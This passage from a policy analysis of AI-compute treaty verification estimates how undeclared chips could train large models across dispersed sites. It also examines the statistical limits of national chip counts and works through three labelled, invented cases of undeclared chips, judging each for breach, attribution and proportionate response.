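Rahman simulated this with at most 16 H100-equivalents at each site and ordinary internet connections of 100 megabits a second. In the cheapest design, 34 sites reached 10^25 operations within two years, using about $31 million of hardware, roughly three times the cost of a single cluster. The total allows for wasted work, which left the sites about 37 per cent as efficient as a single cluster. Because memory was limited, the sites also had to train a smaller model than was ideal, so the result was only as good as an ideal run of 6.4 × 10^24 operations.

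Even at about 15 per cent efficiency, the lowest in Rahman's results, the missing 30,000 chips could do the equivalent of 1.4 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. The loss could be much smaller if the chips were at a few larger sites. Scher and Thiergart use a 30 per cent overhead to illustrate a run split between 20 data centres with 5,000 H100s each. With the same overhead, six such sites holding the missing chips could do the equivalent of about 7 × 10^25 operations in 90 days.

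These results are uncertain because the largest published run of this type used 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about a twentieth of the invented limit, and Rahman's efficiency estimates come from experiments with no more than 16 copies. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think it unlikely that anyone will ever train very powerful models across, say, large numbers of home computers. This is compatible with Rahman's result because a few dozen sites with 16 data-centre chips each are far easier to coordinate than thousands of home computers.

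A treaty should therefore add up all undeclared chips under common control, wherever they are. It should not reduce the total to account for inefficiency, because a chip that wastes part of its work still performs the operations the treaty counts. Chips with separate owners are less worrying, but the state should have to show that the owners really are separate.

### How far the outside count supports an accusation

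The missing chips may not exist. The other parties estimated the total of 1,030,000 from sales records, customs data and visits to some sites. Suppose the state really has 1,000,000 chips, and the estimate has a standard error of 3 per cent, or 30,000 chips. If the errors are normally distributed, the estimate will be at least 30,000 too high about one time in six. With a standard error of 1 per cent, this would happen less than one time in 700.

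If the parties accept a 5 per cent risk of accusing an honest state, a gap of 30,000 chips justifies an accusation only when the standard error is below about 1.8 per cent. To detect a gap of 3,250 chips with a 5 per cent risk of missing it, they would need a standard error of about 0.1 per cent. They probably could not detect one threshold's worth of missing chips from the accounts alone, and inspectors at a large plutonium plant have the same problem with missing plutonium.

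Public estimates are much less precise than that. Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* puts the number of Nvidia A100s for one quarter of 2022 at 215,200, with a range of about 165,500 to 279,500. A national count with the same relative uncertainty would range from about 770,000 to 1.3 million. A tool Epoch AI launched in October 2026 estimates countries' shares of chips from customs records, which miss smuggled chips.

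The gap could also come from converting chips to H100-equivalents at different bit lengths. If 50,000 of the state's chips were a newer model worth 1.7 H100s at 16 bits and 2.3 at 8 bits, the two totals could differ by 30,000 with no chip missing.

The other parties should therefore publish the margin of error with their estimated total and ask for an explanation before they allege a breach. A single building can be better evidence than a national estimate, because if inspectors find 2,500 chips at an address missing from the declaration, they have proved a breach even if nobody knows the true total.

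### Three explanations for the gap

Suppose inspectors then confirm that the state had 1,030,000 chips. Each of the following explanations is invented.

A cloud company mistakenly left 3,750 eight-chip servers out of its return because it counted servers only after they had passed its acceptance tests. The missing servers were spread over 250 declared sites, 15 at each. The ministry added the company's return to the others in good faith.

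The state is in breach because its own declaration was wrong, although the company's mistake is not attributable to it, and no excuse applies. The breach is material on the literal reading of Article 60 but probably not on the severity reading, provided that the company's records show the servers had run only tests and the state corrects its figure. Because one company controlled all the chips, the omission is still well above the capability threshold, and the other parties are therefore entitled to check those records. They should then ask for a corrected declaration and a rule requiring companies to count servers on arrival.

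A supplier sold 30,000 chips to twelve buyers, 2,500 to each, and concealed the sales by keeping them off its books. The customs service had recorded the imports, but the ministry never compared its own figures with the customs records.

The false declaration is attributable to the state, although the supplier's lie is not. The state cannot rely on force majeure, because the ministry could have discovered the sales from the government's own records. On the basic assumptions, no single buyer has enough chips to complete a banned run in 90 days, but together the buyers have more than nine times the number needed. On the severity reading, the breach is probably material while the state cannot say where the chips are and who controls them. If the state quickly finds that twelve unrelated firms are using them for permitted work, the case becomes much more like the company's mistake.

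The other parties could reasonably demand the customs records, access to all twelve buyers and an investigation of the supplier. They could stop selling chips to the state in the meantime, which would be lawful retorsion unless some other treaty obliged them to sell.

**A hidden state cluster.** The defence ministry put all 30,000 chips in one undeclared building and told the officials preparing the declaration to leave it out.

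The cluster and the false declaration are both acts of the state. A plea of necessity would almost certainly fail, even if the government feared an attack on the site, because it could have told the inspectors about it in confidence. The breach is material on both readings because the state hid enough computing power to defeat the treaty's main purpose. But the cluster's existence does not prove that anyone used it for a banned run.

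The other parties should demand immediate access and ask the state to switch the cluster off while inspectors examine its records. They could also give notice under Article 65 that they intend to suspend the treaty. Lifting their own ban on large training runs should be a last resort, because it would add to the danger the treaty was meant to prevent.

The table applies the tests to the three invented explanations. The US grades are those the State Department would probably give under its current definitions.

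| Test | Company's mistake | Supplier's concealed sales | Hidden state cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of the duty to declare | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attribution | The declaration is the state's act; the mistake is not | The declaration and the failure to check are the state's acts; the sales are not | Everything is the state's act |
| Excuse | None | None; force majeure fails | None; necessity fails |
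| Material breach, literal reading | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Material breach, severity reading | Probably not | Probably, until the state accounts for the chips | Yes |
| US grade before proof | Compliance concern | Compliance concern | Compliance concern |
| US grade after proof | Violation of the duty to declare | The same, with a possible concern about the training ban | The same, with a concern about the training ban until someone proves a run |
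| Proportionate response | Correction, checks of the company's records, new counting rule | Access to buyers, customs records, pause in chip sales | Immediate access, shutdown, notice of suspension |

The US grades barely distinguish the three cases. A reader would have to look at the finding on the training ban and at the recommended response to see which case was worst.

### Evidence that would change the explanation

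At first, all three explanations would produce the same gap in the national total. The easiest way to test the company's account is to visit some of its sites. If inspectors choose ten of the 250 at random, they should find about 150 unreported servers, or 1,200 chips. If they find none, the account is false. They should go quickly and check installation dates, because a government with a hidden cluster might try to move chips into the company's buildings before the inspectors arrive.

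The parties can infer less from the absence of a visible data centre. At the rate that Scher and Thiergart use, a cluster of 30,000 H100s would draw about 36 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find facilities above about 10 megawatts unless the owner is actively hiding them. Finding such a site with disguised cooling equipment would be strong evidence of intent. Each of the twelve buyers would need only about 3 megawatts, so satellites could easily miss their facilities even if nobody had tried to hide them.

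Payment records and interviews would reveal more. If the twelve buyers' payments were traced to the defence ministry, the supplier's sales would look like a state programme with a commercial cover. The same would be true if customs officers said they had been told to withhold the import records from the ministry. Baker and colleagues list the people likely to know about undeclared chips, including construction workers, suppliers' staff, accountants and the engineers who use them. If the company had made a mistake, interviewers would probably find people who knew about the servers but saw no reason to hide them.

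Evidence can also suggest that the omission was an administrative failure, for example if the defence ministry had listed its cluster in a published budget and sent the figures to the wrong office. The state would still be in breach, and the cluster's size could still make the breach material on the severity reading, but the other parties would have less reason to doubt the rest of the declaration.

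For ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues suggest increasingly forceful steps, starting with a request for clarification and a closer investigation of the suspect sites or companies. More intrusive checks could follow and, in extreme cases, a demand that the state switch off some or all of its clusters. These steps suit the invented case well because 30,000 chips could complete a banned run in ten days, far less time than the parties might need to agree on what had happened.

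They also suggest partial penalties, so that a state cannot build up a large violation from many small, ambiguous ones. Until the other parties have proved a breach, they should limit such penalties to steps that are lawful anyway, such as a pause in chip sales.
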